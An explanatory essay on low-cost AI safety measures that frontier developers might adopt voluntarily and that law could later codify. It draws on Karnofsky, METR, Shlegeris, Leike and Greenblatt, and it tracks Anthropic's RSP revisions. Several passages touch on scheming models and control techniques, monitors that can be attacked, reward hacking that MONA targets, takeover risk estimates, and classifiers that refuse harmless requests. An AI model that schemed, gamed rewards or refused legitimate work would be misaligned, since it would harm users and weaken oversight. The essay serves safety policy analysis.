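# Cheap AI safety measures that developers might adopt without regulation, and how they could become a baseline for law

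## What the strategy is and who proposed it

One strategy for reducing the dangers of advanced AI is for researchers to find safety measures so cheap that competing companies will adopt them without being legally required to. Once most of the industry uses these measures, legislators write them into law. Holden Karnofsky, who advises the AI company Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, set out the reasoning in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 podcast interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours released that October.

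The strategy concerns a handful of *frontier developers*, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, spoke of perhaps five leading companies and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI besides Anthropic. Competition for customers, investors and researchers limits what each will spend on safety. Staff who test a model for dangerous abilities are not improving the next one, and a rival that skips the tests saves the expense. A measure's *safety tax* is everything a developer gives up to carry it out, whether money, computing power, staff time, speed or customers. A developer's *safety budget* is the total safety tax it is willing or able to accept. Part of the safety tax is *compliance overhead*, the extra work a measure creates for people who do not work on safety, such as an engineer who must now wait for approval before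 copying a file.

The measures address the danger that people may misuse a model, for example to get help with a biological weapon, and the danger that a model may pursue aims its developers never intended and, in the worst case, seek power. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find *jailbreaks*, prompts or series of prompts that get a model to comply anyway. One defence is a *classifier*, a model that reads another model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. Neither the training nor the classifier helps if a thief copies the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer's controls.

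Many companies now publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which protections they will apply when their models reach given capabilities. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that these documents map capabilities to mitigations. In his example, if a model could help a random person make a bioweapon, the company would try to make it hard to jailbreak. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A company makes a *unilateral commitment* when it says it will carry out a measure whatever its competitors do. It makes an *industry-wide recommendation* when it says that all developers should carry out a measure but doesn't promise to do so alone. The *baseline* is the set of safety measures that most frontier developers already carry out, whether or not a law requires them. *Codification* means writing a company practice into a law, rule or official code.

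### Karnofsky's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Many developers do not want to slow down. People who worry about AI often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to go slower but speeds up for fear of the others. Karnofsky thinks this explains almost nothing about AI. Some of the people involved do not believe in the risks, and he suspects that a few would accept a chance of destroying the world for an equal chance of owning the most successful business in history. If Anthropic withdrew, such people would be pleased, since their odds of winning and their recruiting would both improve. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the field, he expects that progress would slow only slightly.

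2. Some measures cost little and cut risk noticeably. Karnofsky's comparison is solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its merits. A safety measure may likewise take a lot of work at the start and cost little to run afterwards. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. The method spread throughout the industry. He acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial improvement with no real bearing on safety.

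3. A competitive company can work out a measure's faults, make it practical and export it. An idea that looks good on paper breaks in a hundred ways when a real company tries it, and often costs more than anyone expected. Staff at a frontier developer can find those faults and fix them until a cheap version is left. Other companies may then need only mild pressure to take it up, because they already compete for talent by claiming to care about safety.

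4. Regulators can build on the result. Company frameworks give them a prototype, with the details of risk management partly worked out, from which they can borrow without copying the text.

In Karnofsky's view, what a safety-minded company should do depends on whether other developers want to slow down. An agreement would be the obvious remedy if every developer secretly wished to do so, and a company that kept racing would be part of the problem. But if many of them intend to race regardless, a company that drops out loses its influence and gets little in return. He likened this position to meeting tigers in the wilderness, where a person who fights back isn't breaking any agreement with the tigers.

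Wiblin gave two reasons to doubt this. The first was that around 2019 to 2021 the field had only a few serious companies, all with leaders who worried about the technology, so if one had held back, the others might have too. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have slowed things more then, but still only moderately. Wiblin also suggested that today's executives may be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky replied that he is well placed to know what the main players say in different settings, and that he would be astonished if Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China secretly wanted to slow down. Outsiders cannot check that. He repeated the view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post written in his own name, not Anthropic's, and added that the situation could change. If he is wrong, cheap measures are still worth having, but the case for working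 on them ahead of a negotiated slowdown is weaker.

A company in a race also needs resources to spend on safety. Karnofsky argued that many of the best people at Anthropic joined because they want it to make that investment, and that their talent gives the company enough slack to do so. Wiblin objected that competition keeps getting fiercer and may soon take up all of Anthropic's resources. Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility" and said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier player in a few years. His third step depends on some safety-minded company being at the frontier.

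He says the goal of the strategy is to make the situation better, and he does not claim that it makes AI safe. He told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he can tell, nobody can bring the risk down to a low level unless government policy plays an important role, because high assurance requires an end to the race and the same rules for everyone. He turns to companies first because he thinks they are far easier to influence than governments, a lesson he takes from the campaign for cage-free eggs.

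Karnofsky also has a large personal interest in Anthropic, whose role he defends. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and co-founder. Wiblin guessed in 2025 that the family's stake was worth tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, which now looks far too low. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Forbes estimated that each co-founder holds roughly 1.8% of the company, and investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026. Those figures would make each co-founder's share worth about $6.8 billion, although all seven have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Karnofsky raised the conflict himself and told listeners to judge his arguments without trusting him. The conflict matters most for his claim that a company must stay at the frontier to do this kind of good, because staying there also makes its shares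 valuable.

### METR's proposal of 2023

The idea of a company policy that regulators could later draw on is older than the interview and goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. METR credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing and language.

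METR wanted each developer to say which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improved. A good policy would have five components:

- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to go on;
- protections, meaning the safeguards a developer needs to contain catastrophic risks;
- evaluation, meaning the procedures for catching early warning signs;
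- response, including whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities outrun safeguards;
- accountability, so that outsiders can verify that the developer keeps to the policy and can criticise changes to it.

Some of this could be very expensive. METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A developer that could not stop users from getting such help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. A developer that could not protect the weights would have to stop developing further models of that kind until its security was good enough. METR suggested an exception because careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. In some scenarios, a developer that had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation, could keep scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board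 and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

METR hoped that the policies would appeal both to people who want a moratorium and to people who think it too early to worry, because development would halt only where tests found danger. It also wanted them to show developers which safeguards to work on first. The important aim for later law was to gain experience, with several developers adopting policies within months, outsiders comparing and criticising them, and the companies learning from running the tests. Regulators could then use methods that had worked in practice and hire people who had used them. METR did not expect the law to be limited to what companies had chosen, and it thought outsiders would probably want higher standards than developers set for themselves.

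METR was blunt about the limits of the approach: "we expect voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI." It edited the paragraph containing that sentence a month after publication, because some readers worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. In the current version, METR says it does not intend them as one.

### A floor for regulation, or the best available

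Karnofsky returned to these aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the day Anthropic released the third version of its RSP, whose development he had led. He recalled planning for both strong and weak political will to reduce AI risk. If it became strong, governments would treat the companies' voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation and add to them, but if it stayed weak, the practices "might be the best we could get".

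The plan is attractive because a working practice has some value whether or not governments are willing to regulate. It assumes that the practices do not themselves affect that willingness, for instance by leading governments to believe that the companies have the problem under control.

Karnofsky expects a floor to help because regulators can much more easily require what developers already do than what nobody yet does. In the policy discussions he has observed, officials care enormously about whether a measure is feasible without unduly slowing the industry, and its use at several companies largely shows that it is. He says this is true of current politics and may not stay true. By his own account, the results so far are modest. A requirement to have something like an RSP is a good part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing, but nothing close to passing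 would require specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

Since 2023 he has put more emphasis on measures that place little burden on companies. He once put more hope in companies agreeing that a demanding safety regime would be desirable, which might make one more likely. He now puts more hope in companies doing a growing number of things that reduce risk without slowing them down, so that the law can require more of them over time. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that burdensome demands with modest benefits pull safety staff away from more useful work, tempt people to satisfy the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose, and turn colleagues against safety in general.

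The new RSP follows this thinking. Anthropic moved its most demanding standards into a section of industry-wide recommendations and gave up what many readers had understood as a unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. Karnofsky maintains that a unilateral pause was never the point, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter under his post sharply disagreed, saying that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The commenter considered the revision a meaningful breach of promise. Nathan Calvin also included the change in a list of complaints about Anthropic, which thezvi reproduced later in 2026 in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A company can withdraw from a voluntary practice, which is a reason to want such practices codified in law.

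### Ten employees at an indifferent company

Karnofsky assumes a company that wants to reduce risk. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, reached a similar conclusion from a much more pessimistic assumption in *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay. He imagined a rushed developer whose leaders claim to care about AI risk but do not take misalignment seriously, and ten employees who do. These employees have some freedom to build what they like, as people at start-ups often do, but they have little political capital, and the company keeps them only as long as letting them work is easier than firing them.

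Any measure the ten install must therefore use little computing power, because they control only a small share of the company's total (commenters disputed how small). It must also add little work for colleagues, who will roll back anything that makes their own jobs harder. It can be complicated as long as only the ten's own team has to deal with the complexity. These constraints drew Shlegeris towards *control* techniques, which aim to keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to.

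Shlegeris considers such a company quite likely, at least if powerful AI arrives soon. The industry's leader might be this careless, or several companies might be about equally advanced and some of them careless. In the first case, he suggests, responsible companies that have fallen behind should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own models. Independent researchers can do such research too, and he expects far more people who worry about catastrophe to be working outside such a company than inside it. Karnofsky's version requires the company exporting a measure to be at the frontier, whereas in Shlegeris's the measure can come from anyone, provided that a few people inside the careless company are ready to install it.

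Commenters doubted that the ten could achieve much. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that "approximately zero" useful measures leave everyone else's workflow untouched, because production systems are complicated and even getting information means bothering other people. Shlegeris answered that Google's systems are more complicated than most. The commenter allowed one possible exception, a monitoring system that reviews AI models' actions inside the company after the fact, which would make some people's work harder, though probably not by much.

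## Working out what a safety measure costs a developer

A developer can pay for a safety measure in several ways, and a measure that uses little computing power may still annoy customers or hold up a release. Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, made an early attempt to separate these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). By an alignment tax he meant any extra cost of aligning an AI system, that is, of getting it to behave as people intend. He distinguished:

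- performance taxes, where the aligned model does worse at some task than the unaligned one;
- development taxes, meaning the researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters that go into aligning it;
- time-to-deployment taxes, meaning the time it takes to turn a model fresh from its initial training into one that is aligned well enough.

Leike's main example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on human feedback to follow instructions. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work had seven sequential steps, from collecting prompts to having people evaluate the result, and took about nine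 months for GPT-3. By 2022 his team could produce a fairly good model within three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code.

A company can't tell from a lower test score how much money it is losing. Leike therefore suggested measuring how much more computing power the aligned model needs, when people use it, to match the unaligned one. If the developer must always generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In his other example, the developer generates four answers for a tenth of all tasks, and he put the tax at 40%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Leike's post pointed out that it should be 30%, because the developer would have generated one of the four answers anyway. It now uses 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the computing power it used before.

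The tax can also be negative. In a comparison, people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A measure like that needs no safety budget because the company would want it anyway. Leike cautioned that the comparison didn't account for content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

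Comparing two finished models misses some costs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) included the revenue a company loses when it decides not to build a product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties, and the advantage it loses by not being first. The cost of a month's delay is hard to state in general, because arriving first may let a company secure customers, scarce hardware and talent, but latecomers can learn from the leader's research and often do better. Askell and colleagues did not claim to know which would hold for AI, and said they were analysing the more pessimistic case.

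### What to measure

For a single measure at a present-day developer, a more detailed list is useful.

| Cost | How a developer can measure it | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in training | Extra processor hours, as a share of the whole training run | Once per model |
| Computing power in use | Extra processing per answer, for answers of equal quality | With every answer |
| Delay per answer | Waiting time with the measure on and off, including the slowest answers | With every answer |
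| Harmless requests refused | Share of known harmless requests that the system refuses only when the measure is on | With every request |
| Engineering time | Staff-weeks to build the measure, then staff-weeks a year to maintain it | Mostly at the start |
| Compliance overhead | Hours that other teams lose to approvals, paperwork and waiting | Whenever the affected task comes up |
| Delay to release | Days added between the end of training and the launch | At each release |
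| Legal exposure from disclosure | Chance of a claim or penalty times its likely size, plus lawyers' time | For as long as someone can rely on the statement |

A developer estimating how much a safety measure delays a release should count only the days by which the release date moves. Two weeks of testing cause no delay if the launch would have taken two more weeks for other reasons.

The business a developer loses by refusing harmless requests is easy to understate. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks all of those but also one harmless request in 200. It then blocks about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Those refusals may fall mostly on a small group, such as biologists, who then have good reason to switch to a competitor. Leike thought something similar might have happened to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Its restrictions got in the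 way of some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more popular. He noted that the products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not be the reason.

Legal exposure is the hardest of these costs to estimate, because it is usually a small chance of a large loss. A developer that publishes a worrying test result, or promises a safeguard and then drops it, gives regulators and litigants something to use against it. But testing can also reduce legal exposure, since releasing an unsafe product may lead to lawsuits, as Askell and colleagues observed.

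Publishing a safety commitment can cause a developer trouble even if nobody sues. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some of companies' safety commitments had turned out not to make sense, and that revising them had been far more painful than he and METR had foreseen. He had expected companies to publish a first version and improve it repeatedly, as they do with products, but outsiders treated revisions as a betrayal. His example was requirements for protecting model weights. He came to think that theft of the weights was only a small part of the danger from a lone bioterrorist, who would need considerable resources to run a stolen model. A developer estimating the cost of a published commitment should therefore include the cost of changing it later.

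### One-off and running costs

A developer pays some of these costs once and others for as long as the measure is in place. Leike observed that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of effort. A fixed cost becomes a smaller share of spending as models become more expensive. A safeguard that costs $10 million to build is 10% of the budget for a $100 million model and 0.1% for a $10 billion one. If a safeguard uses extra computing power for each answer, however, its total cost rises with every new customer.

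Karnofsky's comparison with solar power depends on this distinction. A company that copies a published measure can skip most of the research but must still pay the full running costs, so a measure that was simple to build may not spread if it slows every answer.

Few costs are purely one-off, though. Leike warned that developers will not be able to align much more capable models with the same techniques, because people will struggle to judge the models' work on hard tasks. Developers will need new methods in which AI systems help with the judging, so OpenAI would no longer save months by reusing its old process. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog had a similar worry about cheap ways of controlling AI systems, since many monitors can be attacked and models are getting better at hacking. Staff are a running cost as well. Karnofsky recalled that right after Anthropic adopted its RSP, its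 security team said it needed more people to meet the requirements, and got them.

How much a percentage increase adds to a developer's spending also depends on the original cost. Leike gave the example of a developer that uses AI systems to do alignment research, at 1% of the cost of developing its next model. If safety precautions add 1,000% to the cost of that research, the total is still only 11% of the cost of developing the model. He thought such a tax might be tolerable because the research system has no customers to lose. For a commercial model, whose customers can easily switch to a competitor, he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive.

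### Friction inside the company

Compliance overhead may be the largest cost, but it doesn't appear in the safety team's accounts. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander roughly estimated the cost of a package of duties from recent American bills. The biggest developers would have to publish a safety policy, test their models for the ability to cause mass casualties, and tell the government about alarming results.

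He first estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that run such tests, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. Since companies pay higher salaries, he assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work. He expected the company's next major model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost. But people who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of the cost of training.

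Rohit Krishnan disputed the estimate in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He argued that it works only if a company can keep safety work strictly separate from everything else, which no organisation can do, and that coordination between teams slows the whole cycle of trying something, seeing the result and trying again. Alexander replied in the comments that the tenfold increase already covered this slowdown and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as an insider's view of the extra cost, but objected that friction limits how fast a company can move at all, so its effect may be much bigger than a percentage suggests.

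Neither Alexander nor Krishnan had measurements. Alexander's figure comes from the impressions of a few unnamed employees, and Krishnan did not say how much larger the effect might be. Both could be right about different companies. Suppose a researcher needs four days for each experiment, and a new rule adds a day's wait for approval. If she can do nothing else while she waits, she completes a fifth fewer experiments, even if the approver spends only ten minutes on each request. If she can start on something else, she loses almost no time. A developer could find out which case is closer to its own by timing the same kind of work before and after it introduces the measure.

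Restrictions on sharing information can also make safety measures harder to carry out. A commenter on *Ten people on the inside* feared that a company would keep its departments separate, so that a safety team could not audit risky work itself and would have to persuade someone in every department to do the auditing.

A commenter on Krishnan's post said that the leading companies, with the possible exception of xAI, already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily. If so, a law requiring these measures would cost most of them very little, because it would add only the cost of what they don't already do. The 1% cost would then fall mainly on companies that have yet to start. Companies that already take the measures would still lose the option of stopping.

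### The safety-usefulness model

Once a developer has estimated the cost of each measure, it has to decide which ones to carry out. Shlegeris described a model of that choice in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, published on 8 June 2026. In his model, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness for safety, and it picks the measures that reduce risk most relative to the usefulness lost.

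Someone who wants more safety can improve the techniques, so that the same sacrifice yields more safety, or get the developer to accept a bigger sacrifice. A developer willing to sacrifice slightly more might add one more safeguard, while one willing to sacrifice a great deal might not train or release a model whose risks it cannot control. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano with a similar distinction between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it.

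Shlegeris thinks the model fits two kinds of company. One shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival it considers dangerous is a year behind. The other cares much less about the risks but can be pressured by people who do care, such as valuable employees who might threaten to quit. The company agrees to changes up to some total cost, and the employees ask for the ones that reduce risk most within that limit. Since they work there, they can also see whether the company does what it promised.

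Advocates gain little by urging the first company to spend more on safety, because it already strikes the balance they would choose. They can instead offer it better techniques or better evidence about which risks are real. According to Shlegeris, it will also spend more on safety if it becomes more capable, provided that each further gain in speed is worth less to it than the last. This resembles Karnofsky's argument that talent gives Anthropic slack. Shlegeris adds that the effect is weaker than one might expect, because advances soon reach competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. The second company may spend more if evidence convinces it of the danger, or if more of its valuable staff press for safety.

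"Usefulness" can mean several things, and Shlegeris gives different definitions for different purposes:

- *Avoiding harm by others.* Safety is the chance that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that other people do not cause one.
- *Speed.* Usefulness is how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, compared with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A measure might cost as much as a 20% slowdown of all the company's computing power and labour.
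- *Results from a trustworthy model.* Redwood's research on control defines usefulness as how well things go if the model is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly working against its developer. Safety is how well they go if it is.
- *Whatever the developer wants.* When the developer and the advocate disagree, usefulness is what the developer values and safety is what the advocate values.

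Speed is the most convenient of these for estimating a measure's burden on the developer, because a late release, a diverted team and a share of the computing power can all count towards one slowdown. It leaves out lost customers and legal exposure unless they eventually slow the company down. As Shlegeris points out, the developer also needs a separate account of how its speed affects the overall risk to judge whether a sacrifice is worthwhile.

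### A worked example

Suppose a developer will accept a 3% slowdown and can choose among four measures, each of which removes a fixed share of the risk that the others leave. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Slowdown | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 12% |
| C | 2% | 15% |
| D | 6% | 40% |

The best set within the developer's budget is B and C. Together they leave 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.748 of the risk, so they remove 25.2%. Choosing measures in order of risk removed per point of slowdown would give a worse result. The developer would pick A and then B, which together remove only 20.8%, and the remaining budget would be too small for C.

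Suppose campaigners persuade the company to double its budget to 6%. Its best choice is then D alone, which removes 40%, whereas A, B and C together would remove 32.7%.

Suppose instead that the budget stays at 3% but researchers cut the slowdown from D to 1.5%. The company can then use A, B and D, which leave 0.9 × 0.88 × 0.6 = 0.475 of the risk and remove 52.5%. In this example, the research removes more risk than doubling the budget would, but that depends on how far the slowdown from D falls. If the researchers had cut it only to 3%, the company could have used only D, which would have removed the same 40%. Doubling the budget and cutting D's slowdown to 1.5% would together allow all four measures, with a total slowdown of 5%, and remove 59.6%.

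The multiplication is valid only if the measures work independently, so that each removes the same share of the risk whichever others are used. Two classifiers may well catch the same attacks. If B stops nothing that C doesn't already stop, B and C together remove only 15%, and the company would do better with A and C, which remove 23.5% for less money. Measures can also depend on one another. Classifiers don't stop a thief who copies the model weights, and protecting the weights doesn't stop users who misuse the model through the company's own service. An attacker who finds one route blocked may take the other, and then either measure alone achieves little but the two together achieve a lot.

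The slowdowns may not add up either. Two sets of tests run side by side can delay a release no more than the longer one would alone, while two approvals that need the same manager may delay it longer than either would alone. For these reasons, a developer needs to estimate the cost and effect of whole combinations, since it could choose the wrong set by ranking measures individually.

### When cost does not decide

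All of this assumes that the developer, or whoever is pressuring it, chooses measures by how much they reduce risk relative to their cost. Shlegeris expects this will often be false. A company may act because employees, outside assessors, legislators or the public are pressuring it, and these people may have different beliefs about what is dangerous. The company will then look for the cheapest way to satisfy them.

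Each source of pressure distorts a company's choice of safety measures differently. If employees complain without having thought much about the subject, the company will adopt the cheapest measure that calms them. Outside assessors must justify their conclusions to an audience, so they concentrate on what they can defend, and the company does the same. Legislators must choose required measures in advance and prefer ones that outsiders can verify, and company lobbyists may change the bill before it passes.

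In the worked example, suppose assessors can confirm from outside whether the developer has carried out C, but cannot check A, B or D. A developer that only wants a good assessment will carry out only C, which removes 15% of the risk for a 2% slowdown, even though it could have removed 25.2% for a 3% slowdown. A bigger budget would not help, because the developer has no reason to spend it on measures that assessors cannot check.

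In theory, a law could avoid the problem by limiting the risk itself, for instance by forbidding a company to create more than a certain chance of an AI takeover each year. The company would then have a reason to find the cheapest effective measures. Shlegeris doubts that this will happen. He expects companies to impose yearly takeover risks of around 10% or 20%. He thinks regulators would find these figures insane if they believed them, and that governments would then take far more drastic action. If a company does make the case that it is below a legal limit, he expects to disagree with its risk assessment, not with the limit.

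Where outside pressure decides whether companies adopt a measure, he suggests rating it by its *political feasibility*, meaning how much effort and influence its supporters need to get companies to carry it out. Cost to the developer is an important part of that, but other things may matter more, including how easily people understand the demand, which groups happen to like it and whether anyone can verify it. Cost and other factors both mattered in the cage-free egg campaign, as Karnofsky described it to 80,000 Hours. He said that ten protesters turned up and the company promised to change because it disliked the bad publicity, but that this worked only because there were measures that cost companies little and helped the animals noticeably.

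Political feasibility can also conflict with low cost. Karnofsky has moved towards vaguer safety commitments. These let a company change its methods as the field develops, and he thinks they still put pressure on staff to meet them. A vague commitment costs less to keep and revise, but it gives an assessor or a court less to check. A developer may have to accept some extra cost to make measures verifiable if they are meant to become law.

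Shlegeris also concludes that if companies will adopt a measure only under pressure, it is worth developing techniques that work even when the company doesn't sincerely want them to succeed. This is one reason he has favoured control, which he thinks outsiders can test more reliably than alignment. He still thinks it reasonably likely that a few employees carrying out cheap techniques will be an important source of protection. But he is less enthusiastic about that approach than when he wrote about the ten employees in January 2025, and more interested in pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices.

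## How much cost developers have accepted and refused

Outsiders don't know any frontier developer's safety budget, and the people who could best estimate it have reasons not to. Employees would make their company look reckless if they said how little delay it would tolerate. Campaigners may avoid talking about cheap measures because they hope to get more by asking for expensive ones first. The evidence therefore consists of guesses by a few researchers and a record of what companies have promised, done and withdrawn.

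### Computing power for ten employees

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten worried employees having 3% of their company's computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the essay's ideas with him, explained the figure in the discussion that followed. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, the obvious guess is that ten of them would get 1%. Greenblatt had argued for 3% because colleagues would see other reasons to support some of the ten's work, such as monitoring how people use AI models inside the company and training a model to give forecasts and advice.

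Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind guessed 0.3% (*All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*). He also started from 1%, but lowered it because the ten would not be one of the teams that need large amounts of computing power to make models more capable. Another reason was that the company would presumably get less use from their work than from other researchers' work, since otherwise the others would already be doing it. At a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, the guesses range from $30 million to $300 million.

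Shah did not think the number mattered much, because he believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was about disruption. He was the commenter with experience at Google who doubted that useful measures could avoid disrupting other people's workflows. Hatfield-Dodds agreed in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that people in a fast-moving company get a system to the point where it only just works and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. He also thought 3% was a huge amount for a careless company to give to work on a problem it didn't care about.

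Shah and Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, were more pessimistic than the two people outside frontier developers. None of the four had measurements, but Shah and Hatfield-Dodds have seen what happens when someone asks a busy colleague to change a working system. Shah could imagine a very well-chosen group getting about 1%, but he expected ten safety researchers picked at random to accomplish little. Shlegeris accepted that at least some of the ten would need more hustle and political skill than is usual in the field.

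Developers can also turn down a measure that is ready to use. Shah and his colleagues developed MONA, a training method that rewards each of a model's actions based on an overseer's approval, not on the action's later results. It aims to stop the model from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the developer did not intend. Shah thought a company could use MONA in production almost immediately, but he saw no point in doing so yet because it imposes an alignment tax. Greenblatt doubted that it would be worth the cost, since the same safety budget could be better spent elsewhere. Even people who want AI to be safe, as both do, can reject an affordable measure in favor of others that would use the same money and staff.

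### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt (2025) later set out a wider range of possibilities in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. It ranks five scenarios (one more than the title lists) by how much political will there is to reduce the risk and how much time that political will allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
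| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to increase political will |

The months in Plan C are the company's lead, the time its nearest competitor would need to catch up. A company following this plan would keep developing AI until its systems could take over most safety research. It would then stop making them more capable and use most of its lead to check that they were safe to rely on. Under Plan D, the situation of the ten employees, nobody can order such a stop.

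Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's untestable judgements, but if they are even roughly right, political will makes a very large difference to the risk. He concluded that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D. Cheap measures matter most in Plan D. In Plan C, the company can also adopt some expensive ones, but only while it is ahead, because a company with no lead would fall behind if it stopped for six months, however worried its leaders were.

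### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI once promised its safety researchers far more than 3%. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It said that over four years it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

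According to Hatfield-Dodds, OpenAI promised the computing power and then took it away from the team. He works for a competitor, and OpenAI may have used some of that computing power for safety work elsewhere in the company. But OpenAI made the promise to that team, which lasted less than one of the four years.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by 2023. If a company's capacity grows tenfold, 20% of the old capacity is 2% of the new. Hatfield-Dodds could therefore write that 3% of a company's computing power was probably more than OpenAI had promised.

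A promise to reserve a share of computing power for safety work is easy to understand but hard to keep, because the company's product and research teams want the same chips. The company has to keep the promise again every time chips are short, and outsiders can't see how it divides them.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Anthropic's RSP provides a more detailed record, because the company listed the safeguards it would pay for and later revised the list. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models.

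Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company now separates from its own commitments. Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The main differences in what Anthropic promises are as follows.

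| Subject | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 protections, including classifiers and security controls | Unilateral commitment to keep at least these protections |
| Theft of model weights by states | Stronger security required for more capable models | Industry-wide recommendation of RAND Security Level 4 |
| AI that automates much of AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Industry-wide recommendation to provide a "strong argument"; unilateral commitment to pursue relevant goals in Anthropic's own plan |
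| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment, subject to an escape clause | No commitment to pause |

RAND, an American research institute, defines security levels by how capable an attacker a company could withstand. Anthropic also raised the capability level at which its promises about automated research take effect. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but it is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

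In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable, and not as hard commitments. Anthropic withdrew promises about the future, but Williams and Freund emphasise that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

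### The protections Anthropic paid for

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections show that a frontier developer will accept more than a trivial amount of work for safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described what even moderate resistance to jailbreaks required. Staff had to build classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep updating both. They had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and get the partners who offer Anthropic's models on other platforms to use the same classifiers. Much of this depended on people in other departments who had different priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

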